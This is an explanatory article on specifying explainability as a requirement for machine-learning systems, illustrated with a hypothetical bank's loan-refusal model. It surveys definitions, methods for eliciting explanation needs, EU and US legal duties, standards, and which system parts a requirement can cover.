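# Explainability as a non-functional requirement for machine-learning models, pipelines and results

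## What it means to require that a machine-learning system be explainable

Explainability is a software quality. A system is explainable when a person or tool can make part of it, such as its general behaviour or its reason for a certain output, understandable to the people who need to understand it. The topic is older than the present interest in AI, and Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, date the first major work on it to 1984. Machine learning has made the problem harder because a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. When a conventional program does something odd, an engineer can read the rule responsible. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), an interview study with data scientists, reports that machine-learning developers mostly leave the learning algorithm's code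 alone and change the training data instead, which makes the finished system hard to understand.

Requiring explainability means writing it into the system's specification, alongside requirements such as speed and security, so that the builders have to provide it and someone can check whether they did. One obstacle is that people who ask for an explainable system often don't make clear what they want. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) begins with this problem, and later definitions mostly amend the one it gives.

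### Functions and qualities

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with specifying systems, distinguishes functional requirements, which state what a system must be able to do, from non-functional requirements, which state what qualities it should have. SEBoK's *Non-Functional Requirements (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a systems engineering reference work, lists availability, reliability, maintainability, safety and security as typical examples of non-functional requirements.

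Practitioners have never quite agreed on what separates functional from non-functional requirements. Glinz, in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), compared thirteen sources and found that they differed in their concepts as well as their wording; two of them, both official standards, did not define the term. He defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". Attributes cover performance (time, volume, throughput) and specific qualities such as usability. A constraint limits the choice of solutions further than the other requirements already do, for instance because of a law.

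For a lending system, "calculate a default probability for every application" is a functional requirement. "Do it within two seconds" is an attribute, and "never use the applicant's nationality" is a constraint. "Refused applicants must be able to understand why" looks like an attribute too, although some researchers dispute that.

### A bank, a model and a refusal

A hypothetical bank trains a model on its records of past loans, including who repaid, to predict the probability that a new applicant will default (fail to repay). The model has four inputs: income, debt ratio (the share of income spent on repaying debts), years employed and missed payments. The bank refuses everyone whose predicted probability is above 0.25. One applicant earns 32,000 a year, has a debt ratio of 0.45, has been employed for two years and has missed three payments. The model predicts a probability of 0.31 for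 her, so the bank refuses her the loan.

Several stages produce that number. The old loan records are the training data. A pipeline cleans them, labels each loan as repaid or defaulted, builds the four inputs and trains the model. The model maps any applicant's inputs to a probability, and each probability is a result. The rest of the system includes the application form, the 0.25 cut-off, the refusal letter and the staff who take complaints. The bank can require any one of these parts to be explainable, but making one explainable may not make the others any easier to explain.

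Four groups have reason to want a lending system to be explainable. Applicants are affected by its decisions, loan officers use its outputs and have to defend them to customers, auditors check that the lending is sound and lawful, and developers look for errors. These people differ in what they already know and how much time they have, so the same explanation will rarely suit them all.

### A definition with slots

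Köhl and colleagues first define an explanation, then an explainable system. E is an explanation for a target group G in circumstances C if taking it in under those circumstances makes any representative member of G understand some aspect Y of X, the thing to be explained, which philosophers of science call the explanandum. A system S is explainable to G in C if some means M can produce such an E.

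Filling in the slots takes most of the effort. Here they are filled in for the refused applicant and for an auditor of the same invented bank.

| Slot | Refused applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | the loan system | the loan system |
| Target group (G) | adults with no training in statistics | bank auditors who know credit risk |
| Context (C) | at home, with a few minutes and nobody to ask | a yearly review lasting several days, with access to records and staff |
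| Explanandum (X) | her own refusal | the trained model |
| Aspect (Y) | which of her figures pushed the prediction above 0.25 | how predicted risk moves with each input, across all applicants |
| Means (M) | software that writes letters, or a loan officer on the phone | the developers, with an analysis tool |
| Explanation (E) | a half-page letter about missed payments and debt ratio | a technical report with charts and test results |

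Only the first row is the same. If the bank sends the auditor's report to the applicant, it has explained nothing to her, and her letter is nearly useless to an auditor who wants to know how the model treats everybody else. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, an earlier paper by two of the same authors, conclude that explainability is "not an absolute requirement but relative". The claim "our model is explainable" is therefore incomplete, like "the shop is nearer". For everyday use, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, pass on a plainer version as four questions: to whom, what, in what kind of situation, and who explains?

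In the definition, "any representative member" of a group means anyone with the knowledge and abilities characteristic of that group, not every member. In Bohlender and Köhl's example of a car's navigation system, a map symbol can still count as an explanation for drivers in general even though some drivers cannot read maps. This is sensible, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever describes the group. A bank, for example, can make the requirement easier to meet by describing its typical applicant as comfortable with percentages.

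The means can be almost anything, including a printed manual or a human expert. A bank with a completely opaque model could therefore, in principle, satisfy the definition by employing loan officers who had a reliable source of information about the model. Bohlender and Köhl require an explanation to contain true information about its object, so a made-up story that satisfies the listener does not count, and neither does the listener's feeling of having understood. If the letter gave "internal policy" as the reason and the applicant was satisfied, she would still not know that her missed payments mattered.

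The definition requires only that the means *can* produce an explanation, a gap that Bohlender and Köhl acknowledge in their own version. A bank whose software could write a perfect letter explaining each refusal, but which never sends one, still has an explainable system in this sense. Bohlender and Köhl left the problem for a later treatment of contexts. A specification writer can close the gap more simply by adding a second requirement that the letter be sent with every refusal.

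### Making people understand, or helping them to

Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers, held a workshop with philosophers and psychologists, and proposed a definition of the same general form. Under their definition, a system is explainable with respect to an aspect, for an addressee and in a context, if an explainer gives information that "enables" the addressee to understand that aspect. They fault Köhl and colleagues for leaving open what is to be explained, which seems only partly fair because their own definition also leaves it as a variable. Their list of candidates from the literature is more useful: a system's reasoning, its internals, its intentions, its behaviour, a particular decision, its performance, and its knowledge about the user.

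Chazette and colleagues are also stricter about human intermediaries. In their example, a patient cannot interpret a diagnostic system's findings, so a physician explains them. The definition as written allows this, but Chazette and colleagues focus on systems that explain themselves directly. From that perspective, the system is explainable only if the physician was always the intended audience. The loan officer on the phone is in the physician's position, so the specification must state whether she counts as part of the bank's explainable system.

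*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) is the most recent attempt to reconcile the definitions. It makes the "aspect" part of the explanandum (the thing to be explained), adds the goal of the explanation, and separates the system that explains from the system that needs explaining, each with its own context. In the paper's example, a coffee machine refuses an order and the customer gives up. Only later does an app on his phone tell him that the machine was cleaning itself. The refusal and the explanation came from different software, at different times and in different places. Bank lending often works this way. A credit model outputs 0.31, a separate program turns that into a letter, and the applicant reads it the following week. Distinguishing the two systems makes it natural to ask whether the letter-writing program has access to what the model computed.

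They also replace the 2022 article's "enables" with a weaker phrase from Chazette's 2023 doctoral thesis, defining an explanation as information that "contributes to" a person's understanding. They argue that explaining is usually an exchange in which several pieces of information go back and forth until the need is met, so no single piece is enough by itself.

What the bank has to test depends on the verb in the requirement. If the letter must *make* refused applicants understand, the bank has to say in advance what an applicant who understands can do, such as name the inputs that counted against her, and then check that representative readers can do it. If they cannot, the letter does not count as an explanation, even if it helped. If the letter need only *contribute* to understanding, the bank has to compare readers with and without it, or the same readers before and after, and any improvement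 is enough. This test is much easier to pass, because a letter that leaves applicants only slightly less confused still contributes. "Enables" falls somewhere between the two, since a clear letter that the applicant throws away unread arguably enabled her to understand but did not make her understand.

The weaker verb, "contributes", fits real conversations better and lets the bank count a letter, a glossary and a phone call as parts of one explanation. But every part might contribute something while no one is responsible for whether the applicant understands. The writer could fix this by putting a definite end state in the goal slot. For a requirement that somebody must sign off, the stronger verb seems the better default for the whole explanation, with "contributes" kept for its parts.

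Both verbs depend on the word "understand", which nobody has completely defined. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a matter of human abilities, which at least gives a tester something to observe. Chazette and colleagues point to questionnaires and usability tests. Bohlender and Köhl warn that an engineer who receives a finished fix for a bug can repair the bug without understanding it. Similarly, if a bank tells a loan applicant to "clear your smallest debt and reapply", she might get her loan next time and still not know why her first application failed.

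Leue and colleagues finally tighten their definition to require that an explanation consist of *provably correct* information and contribute *measurably*. They support this only thinly, with two imagined traffic scenarios, and the first condition is hard to apply to machine learning. They argue that complete correctness is achievable because software systems correspond to models from the ground up. That is plausible for a coffee machine's cleaning routine. Some statements about a trained model also meet this condition. For example, anyone can rerun the bank's model with one missed payment instead of three and see whether the output drops below 0.25. But a simple summary of how a complicated model behaves over all applicants is nearly always an approximation that is wrong in places, so it would not count as an explanation under the tightened definition. For such summaries, it makes more sense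 to require a stated degree of accuracy than a proof.

### Interpretability and transparency

Writers use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently. Chazette and colleagues observe that some papers treat the first two as synonyms and others do not. Leue and colleagues, adapting an earlier survey, describe interpretability as the ability to provide meaning to a human in understandable terms, and explainability as the ability to provide information that helps a human understand a system. Real cases would be hard to sort using these two descriptions.

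Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, find a clearer difference in what the communities study. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining models, mostly mean explanations of a model or of the reasons for its outputs, which Droste and colleagues classify as interpretability. In their account, explainability as a software requirement also covers privacy explanations (what happens to a person's data), explanations of how to operate the system, and explanations of terms from the subject area. The refused applicant might need all of these. She may have questions unrelated to the inside of the model, such as what a debt ratio is or where on the form to enter freelance income.

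The definition of transparency varies even more. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) cites a scheme in which explainability is one component of transparency, along with traceability and communication. Chazette and colleagues treat transparency as a separate quality that explanations help to achieve.

From here on, *transparency* means that information about a system is open to inspection. An *interpretable model* is one whose structure a person can follow, such as a short decision tree. *Explainability* means, as in the definitions above, that some part of the system can be made understandable to a stated audience in a stated context. Any of these can occur without the others. Bohlender and Köhl's navigation system logs traffic messages that contain the reason for a strange detour, but only an engineer can use the log, so the system is transparent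 without being explainable to the driver. A bank whose model is unreadable can still give an applicant an accurate reason for refusing her. A four-line decision tree explains little to someone who does not know what "debt ratio" means.

### Is it really non-functional?

Sporsem and colleagues give the usual argument for calling explainability non-functional, which is that it constrains how engineers implement a system and does not specify a function. The obvious objection is that engineers meet the requirement by building functions, such as an explanation screen or letter generator, which take inputs and produce outputs like any other feature. In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) therefore class explainability as an essential functional requirement, while recognising that it is normally treated as non-functional.

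Glinz had answered the general form of this objection long before, using an example about security. The requirement "Prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional, and it remains so if the writer sets a maximum probability for a successful break-in. If the writer refines it into a rule that the database grants access only to users with a valid name and password, it becomes a functional requirement, though it is still about security. Chazette and colleagues describe translating an abstract quality goal into concrete functionality as ordinary work for software engineers. On this view, an explanation screen serves explainability as a password prompt serves security, and explainability is no more a function than security is.

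Glinz's remedy is to classify a requirement by the reason for stating it, not by its wording. Suppose the bank's specification contains the line "print on each refusal letter the two inputs that raised the prediction most". If the bank wrote it so that applicants would understand their refusals, the underlying concern is a quality. If the bank wanted to specify the letter's content for its own sake, because reasons are part of the service it offers, the concern is behaviour and the line is a functional requirement. So Habiba and colleagues have a case when the explanation is itself the product, but their argument does not extend to explainability in general.

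The boundary between functional and non-functional requirements is no clearer for older qualities than for explainability. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) classified 530 requirements that 11 industrial specifications had labelled as non-functional or quality requirements, after splitting the compound ones. Three quarters described the system's behaviour, such as its response time, and the rest concerned how it was built or represented, such as the programming language. Two of the researchers classified the requirements together, and another pair might have classified some differently, but behavioural requirements would probably still have been the majority. The paper concludes that engineers can handle many so-called non-functional requirements much as they handle functional ones.

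Whether explainability is called functional or non-functional matters less than what people do because of the label. Specifications tend to state non-functional requirements vaguely and without numbers, which makes them untestable. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) points out that explainability is especially prone to this because the requirement has to be verifiable even though it describes communication with a user. If explainability is called functional, people may test only whether an explanation is present and not whether the reader understands it. A tester can confirm in minutes that every refusal letter from the bank names two inputs, but the system will pass even if applicants don't know what "debt ratio: 0.45" refers to. The specification needs to state both the quality (applicants understand the letter) and the function (the letter names two inputs), and to link them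 so that developers know which feature to change when applicants don't understand the letter.

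## Where explainability requirements come from: people and laws

To specify an explainability requirement, the bank has to find out who needs to understand what, and in what situation. It can learn much of this from applicants, loan officers and others who deal with the system. Laws impose further duties on the bank, even if no applicant asks a question, and technical standards offer guidance on meeting them.

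Researchers use the term *explanation need* for a gap in someone's knowledge of a system that the person wants to close. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026) distinguish explicit needs, such as a user asking why an app wants their location, from implicit ones, which an analyst must infer from confusion or surprise. A need is not yet a requirement, because better design can sometimes remove it without any explanation, as Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Explanation Needs*. If applicants keep asking where to enter freelance income, the bank may do better to redesign the form than to add a help text.

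### What people want explained

In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of explanation needs that several later studies use. They asked 84 adults to name the three programs they had used most recently, then asked what had confused or frustrated them and what they still wanted to know. Three researchers found 315 explanation needs in the answers. The questions in the last column are invented examples of what each category might contain at the bank.

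| Category | Needs | Share | Invented question from a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction (operating, navigating or learning the software) | 159 | 50.5% | Where do I enter freelance income? |
| System behaviour (what the software did and why) | 95 | 30.2% | Why did you refuse me? |
| Domain knowledge (terms and elements particular to the field or system) | 27 | 8.6% | What is a debt ratio? |
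| Privacy and security | 23 | 7.3% | Who can see my payment history? |
| User interface (design choices and changes) | 11 | 3.5% | Where did the upload button go? |

Algorithms and their outputs, the main subject of explainable AI research, account for only 15 of the 315 needs, or 4.8%. That figure probably doesn't apply to lending, because the participants mostly described messengers, office programs and websites, few of which make decisions with major consequences for someone. The proportions also varied widely within the study: interaction made up 75% of the needs for productivity software but 20% for systems software such as password managers, which had only ten needs in total. The bank can use the five categories as a checklist, but it has to work out its own proportions.

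Those proportions will differ between audiences too. In a position paper, Droste and colleagues imagine software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. In their example, dermatologists want to know why the system chose one diagnosis over another, while patients want to know what the medical terms mean and how to take a usable photograph.

### Interviews, surveys and focus groups

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compares three ways of collecting explainability needs at a large German IT consulting company, using its web-based personnel management software as the test case. Twelve people took part in two focus groups (moderated group discussions), 18 gave interviews, and 188 gave usable answers to an online survey. One focus group and half the interviewees used the taxonomy from the start. The rest, including everyone in the survey, first named needs freely,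 then saw the taxonomy. The table covers only those who started without it.

| Method | People | Distinct needs before taxonomy | Distinct needs in total | Total per person | Per person-hour before taxonomy | Per person-hour overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 19 | 27 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 96 | 133 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 327 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 9.3 |

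Interviews were the most efficient method and the survey collected the most needs overall, so Klünder recommends combining them. The person-hours include both the participants' and the moderator's time. A survey has no moderator, so a bank that is short of analysts but has plenty of customers could reasonably prefer a survey. It would have to expect dropouts, because only 277 of the 895 people who started this survey finished it.

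About a fifth of the needs in the survey were repeats. These are useful for deciding which explanations to build first, although the study treats them as redundancy. One need came up 17 times, and nobody could have learned from nine interviews that it was so common.

The timing of the taxonomy seemed to matter as well. Interviewees who saw it late named an average of 14.8 distinct needs, against 11.7 for those who had it from the start. The size of this difference is uncertain, because each group had only nine people and the late group's sessions ran a few minutes longer. Still, asking open questions before showing the taxonomy takes little extra effort. The taxonomy also prompted people to consider needs they had missed, as none of the nine interviewees who began without it mentioned privacy or security until they saw it. The evidence from focus groups is weaker still, since there was only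 one group per condition.

All of these methods work best when people have software to react to. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, tried collecting needs from written use cases, step-by-step descriptions of how a person and a system interact. Thirteen employees of a German company read twelve use cases and noted where they would want an explanation. They produced 153 needs, 105 about a new program for designing electrical grids and 48 about Microsoft Teams, which they already used daily. A bank could do the same with steps such as "the system refuses the application" before anyone trains a model. The method can miss needs about the user interface. Only one of the 153 concerned it, as one would expect, because the readers couldn't see it. All thirteen also had technical backgrounds, unlike most loan applicants.

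Once software is in use, its public reviews are a further, inexpensive source of explainability requirements, but few reviews clearly express a need for explanation. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), an early example, started from 1,730 reviews and ended with 77 that did. Of the 4,495 reviews in the newer collection by Obaidi and colleagues, 2,185 contain a need, but the team chose reviews so as to include many needs, so the ratio does not measure demand. The collection is more useful for showing how users express their needs. A third of those 2,185 reviews only implied the need, and more than a third contained several needs.

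Obaidi and colleagues therefore label each need in four ways, by its relation to a point in time such as an update, any unexpected behaviour, the kind of feature issue, and the part of the system concerned. The question "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" gets labels for the update, the changed feature and the component. The labels are hard to apply consistently. In a test on 104 reviews, two raters agreed on all four labels for only 35.

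A company can partly automate the sorting. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) describes a process for a navigation app in which a word filter proposes categories, engineers check them, and the team then looks for sources that could answer each need. The bank's nearest equivalent to app reviews would be complaints and calls to the help line. According to Droste and colleagues, people rarely write app reviews unless something has annoyed them a lot. Complaints and calls have the same weakness, so if an applicant goes to another lender without contacting the bank, it has no record of what she didn't understand.

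### The trouble with asking

Most applicants will say yes if asked whether they would like an explanation. Deters and colleagues call this the *why-not mentality*: an explanation on offer seems to have no drawbacks, so people accept it whether or not they need it. Explanations do have drawbacks, such as more to read, more stress and sometimes less trust when they expose a flaw, but people don't experience these while answering a questionnaire. If the bank asked about each of its four inputs in turn, it might conclude that applicants want four detailed explanations, and then send a letter that few of them read to the end.

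Open questions avoid this prompt but introduce *hypothetical bias*, the errors people make when they judge situations they are not in. An applicant who has never been refused a loan can only guess what would confuse her about a refusal. Droste and colleagues at least partly avoided both problems by asking people about confusion they remembered from programs they had used. Although memory can be faulty, these answers drew on real experience.

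Another approach is to observe which explanations people request. Deters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers added an explainer to a program, let users ask about any part of it at any moment, and counted which explanations they requested. Each request took the user some time, so it was better evidence of need than answering yes on a form. The drawback is that someone has to write every explanation in advance, including those that nobody will open.

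Deters and colleagues looked for signs that a user needs an explanation which software could record automatically. They asked 66 people what they had done and felt when something in a program puzzled them, and catalogued 17 behaviours, eight system events, six physical reactions and eight emotions. The most frequently mentioned behaviour was going back and forth between screens (44 mentions). For 82 of 99 needs for explanation about interaction, the person described behaviour that software could in principle detect. The proportion was far lower for needs about domain knowledge (4 of 15) and about privacy and security (1 of 11).

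This catalogue is based on what people remember doing, and nobody has tested how often the signs appear when there is no need. The low figures are also a concern for the bank. An applicant who doesn't know what a debt ratio is may stop reading, and an explanation sent by letter produces no clicks to record.

Bodily signals have so far been no better at showing when people need an explanation. Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, gave nine people a biometric watch and a set of Microsoft Excel tasks with three planted difficulties: rotating text by 45 degrees, making a chart that would not look like the one in the instructions, and creating a "pivot table" without being told what that was. They used screen recordings to identify when someone needed an explanation. Of 19 peaks in skin conductance, 68% fell at such a moment. But the peaks coincided with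 only one of five needs in the text task and four of seven in the chart task, and four of the nine people had no peaks at all. Outliers in blood volume pulse matched more of the chart needs, six of seven, but were wrong 73% of the time overall. The recordings showed no one confused by the pivot table, which may mean that people understood it or that confusion over a word doesn't show on a screen.

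The evidence is mixed on whether the bank can predict a person's explainability needs from what it already knows about them. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?*, found only two significant correlations between needs and mood or demographics, both concerning the user interface. *Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025), a study of 40 German dairy farmers, found that age, experience with technology and confidence in using it correlated with the explanations they wanted. The study sorted the farmers into five personas, or typical users, some content with little detail and others wanting full transparency. With only 40 people in five groups, the boundaries could easily shift in a larger sample. Groen, Deters and colleagues recommend personas for a general assessment of needs early in development, and that limited use seems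 appropriate.

### How often practitioners name explainability

The people who build machine-learning systems can also ask for explainability. The best-known figure on how many do comes from a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, reported in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024). Respondents could choose several non-functional requirements that typically play a major role in their projects, and about 38% chose explainability.

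| Requirement | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 69.8% |
| Model reliability | 42.7% |
| System performance | 40.8% |
| Model explainability | 37.7% |
| Usability | 29.6% |

About 11% said their projects didn't consider non-functional requirements at all. The answers date from January to April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Kalinowski and colleagues give a confidence interval of 37.5% to 38.0%, which is misleadingly precise. With at most 188 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and this was a convenience sample recruited through partner companies and social media. A fair reading is that the figure was somewhere between a third and a half in 2022.

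A newer survey doesn't replace this figure because it covers a different question. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research should put foundations before ad-hoc methods, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about their goals in using explainability methods and how far they achieved them. All 34 had already used such methods, so their answers can't show how many practitioners want explainability.

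People can also call explainability important without being able to specify it. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) had eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck think aloud as they collected, wrote and checked explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and in brainstorming they drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to measure. Only the groups that checked the requirements against regulations explicitly mentioned the law, and they struggled with its abstract terms, with no lawyer present. Eight people at one company can't represent an industry, but reading the provisions makes their difficulty with the legal wording easy to believe.

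### Laws on documentation

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank's loan system would therefore be high-risk if the bank lent in the EU.

Article 13 applies to the system as a whole. It requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use and to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the bank, so Article 13 directly benefits staff such as loan officers but not the refused applicant. Annex IV covers the model, the pipeline and the training data. It lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the general logic of the system, the main design choices, where the training data came from, and how the developers labelled and cleaned it. Authorities and assessors read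 this documentation to check compliance.

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, saw these two purposes in the European Commission's original proposal. They called one "user-empowering", because it helps people operate the system correctly, and the other "compliance-oriented". They linked the first to the proposal's rules on human oversight, which require that a supervisor be able to interpret an output and override it if necessary. A loan officer who can't tell why the model produced 0.31 has little basis for overriding it.

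Neither provision includes a way to measure explainability. Article 13 has no test for whether a deployer can interpret an output, and a complete Annex IV file may still be unreadable. Sovrano and colleagues argued that a suitable metric would have to capture risks to people's rights, work for every kind of model, adapt to different audiences, and be open and reproducible. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because adapting to an audience usually means testing on people, whose judgements vary.

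The bank has until 2 December 2027 to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to that date for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Laws on individual decisions

Article 86 of the AI Act concerns individual results. If a decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right. It is in a different chapter from the developers' duties, so the bank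 should check its starting date separately.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a person already has the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in a fully automated decision about her, such as a refusal, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. Sovrano and colleagues note that lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

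The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

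For the bank's applicant, this could mean a letter stating whether fewer missed payments would have brought her prediction under 0.25. That is a counterfactual explanation, one of several ways to explain a single result. The ruling clearly excludes some bad explanations but provides no test for whether an explanation is intelligible.

In the US, the same refusal falls under credit rules that are much older than machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, though the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Missed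 payments" could therefore be sufficient in the US, where an EU court might want to know how much they mattered. These duties remain in force. Federal regulators have published guidance on applying them to complex algorithms, but withdrawing that guidance wouldn't remove the duties, which come from the statute and the regulation.

Regulation B is unusual in stressing that the reasons given must be accurate. Accuracy and clarity need separate tests, and Sovrano and colleagues even treat truthfulness as a different property from explainability. US law prohibits inaccurate reasons more plainly than confusing ones, and it sets no numerical standard for accuracy or clarity.

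### Standards

Two technical standards address some of the questions that the laws leave open. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes different stakeholders' explainability objectives and ways to meet them throughout a system's life, for both models and whole systems. It provides options and vocabulary but doesn't set a score that the bank's letter must reach.

The IEEE standard 7001-2021 comes closer to a testable requirement. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for autonomous systems, with a separate scale for each group, such as users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires documentation, and a higher level requires a function that lets them ask why the system did what it just did. A specification can therefore name an audience and a level, and a tester can check whether the system has the features that level requires. Like counting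 the inputs named in a refusal letter, this check shows only that an explanation is present.

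## The parts of a machine-learning system that can be required to be explainable

A law or standard can name the audience for an explanation without specifying which part of the system that audience has to understand. If the bank writes "the system must be explainable to auditors", it could mean the old loan records, the way the developers trained the model, the model itself, single refusals or the lending process as a whole. The part that a requirement applies to is its *scope*. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) argues that most explainability methods explain a model's outputs but not the work that leads up to them.

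### Five elements

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, divide a machine-learning system into five elements: the training data, the learning algorithm, the model it builds, the results of applying the model, and the system as a whole. For each of 19 qualities, they mark in a table the elements for which it could be sensibly defined. Six rows of the table show how much the marked elements vary between qualities.

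| Quality | Training data | Algorithm | Model | Results | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Transparency | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Usability | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeatability | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fairness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Traceability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All 19 qualities apply to the whole system, but only 11 apply to the training data. A quality can also mean different things for different elements. An algorithm is usable if people can easily learn to train models with it, while results are usable if people can understand and act on them. The meaning of explainability changes too, since a developer may understand how the bank's learning method works but not know why one applicant got 0.31.

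The table is based on discussion among the three researchers. Their database search for explainability returned 706 publications. Each researcher judged the relevance of the same 50 papers from their titles and abstracts, and after discussing their disagreements they kept 44. In further meetings they compared each quality with each element, using their definitions, their experience and the abstracts. They call the result an initial estimate and explain their reasoning for a few qualities, but not for explainability.

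The researchers also agreed rather poorly about which explainability papers were relevant. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa can be low when nearly every paper belongs in one category, because people who usually answer "relevant" will often agree by accident. That can't fully explain the low score, though, because the researchers also kept 44 of 50 papers on transparency, and kappa there was 0.70. If about 88% of the individual votes were "relevant" in both cases, chance alone would produce 79% agreement, and any two researchers would have agreed on roughly 84% of the explainability papers and 94% of the transparency papers.

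These figures concern the relevance of papers, and Habibullah and colleagues give no measure of agreement for the table itself. Still, people who disagree about what counts as a paper on explainability may well mean different things when they discuss whether data can be explainable. The explainability row is the considered opinion of three experts, so a specification writer with a good reason can depart from it.

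### From algorithm to pipeline

Two years later, *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, by the same researchers (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024), replaced the "algorithm" column with "ML pipeline" and added a template for individual requirements with a scope field. The new table is an example for a car's perception system, which detects objects around the vehicle. Explainability again applies to everything except training data. Five practitioners commented on the framework in interviews, and two said that scoping helped with setting priorities and discussing trade-offs. The interviews covered the framework's steps, so they did not test the explainability row.

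The new column suits the bank much better. The bank's learning algorithm may be a standard textbook method, while the choices specific to the bank, such as which records to drop and how late a payment must be to count as missed, are in the pipeline.

"Explainable pipeline" is ambiguous. In the framework's example, a requirement on the pipeline's accuracy means that every model it produces must reach a minimum accuracy. By analogy, an explainable pipeline could be one that produces only explainable models. It could also be one whose steps people can understand, which is the sense used here. Under this second sense, the bank could have an explainable pipeline, with every step clearly documented, that still produces an unreadable model. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) uses "data pipeline" differently, for software that turns live data into model inputs once the system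 is running. At the bank, that would be the code that calculates a debt ratio from the application form.

*Scoping of Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues, 2024) separates these parts more finely. It lists components found in a non-systematic literature review and groups them as follows. The last column applies the grouping to the bank.

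| Group | Components | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Training, validation and test data; the pipeline; components for testing models | Old loan records; cleaning and training; tests before launch |
| Operation | Trained models; runtime data; components for evaluating models | The model in use; applicants' figures; checks on its predictions |
| Interfacing with machine learning | Model use, monitoring and governance | The 0.25 cut-off; alerts; approval of new versions |
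| Other | The rest of the software | The application form; the printing of letters |

They also sort components by the kind of information they contain: structured code, scripts, data or models. They expect the kind of information to affect how engineers measure a quality such as maintainability. The map shows that the list of five elements has no separate place for runtime data, but it doesn't settle where explainability applies.

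If a credit agency tells the bank that the applicant missed three payments when she missed only one, the model can work exactly as designed, and a perfect account of it would not reveal the mistake. She needs to see the figure the bank used and where it came from. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addresses this in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, including a "data explanation" that covers the input data for a specific decision and their sources. A bank that works from the five elements could put this under results, but might forget to.

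### Can training data be explainable?

The case for leaving training data out begins with Habibullah and colleagues' definition of explainability as the extent to which people can explain a system's "internal mechanics" in human terms. A table of old loans has no mechanics, since it doesn't decide anything. Habibullah and colleagues reason similarly about usability, asking whether a user "learns" data and concluding that what people call usable data is a matter of data quality.

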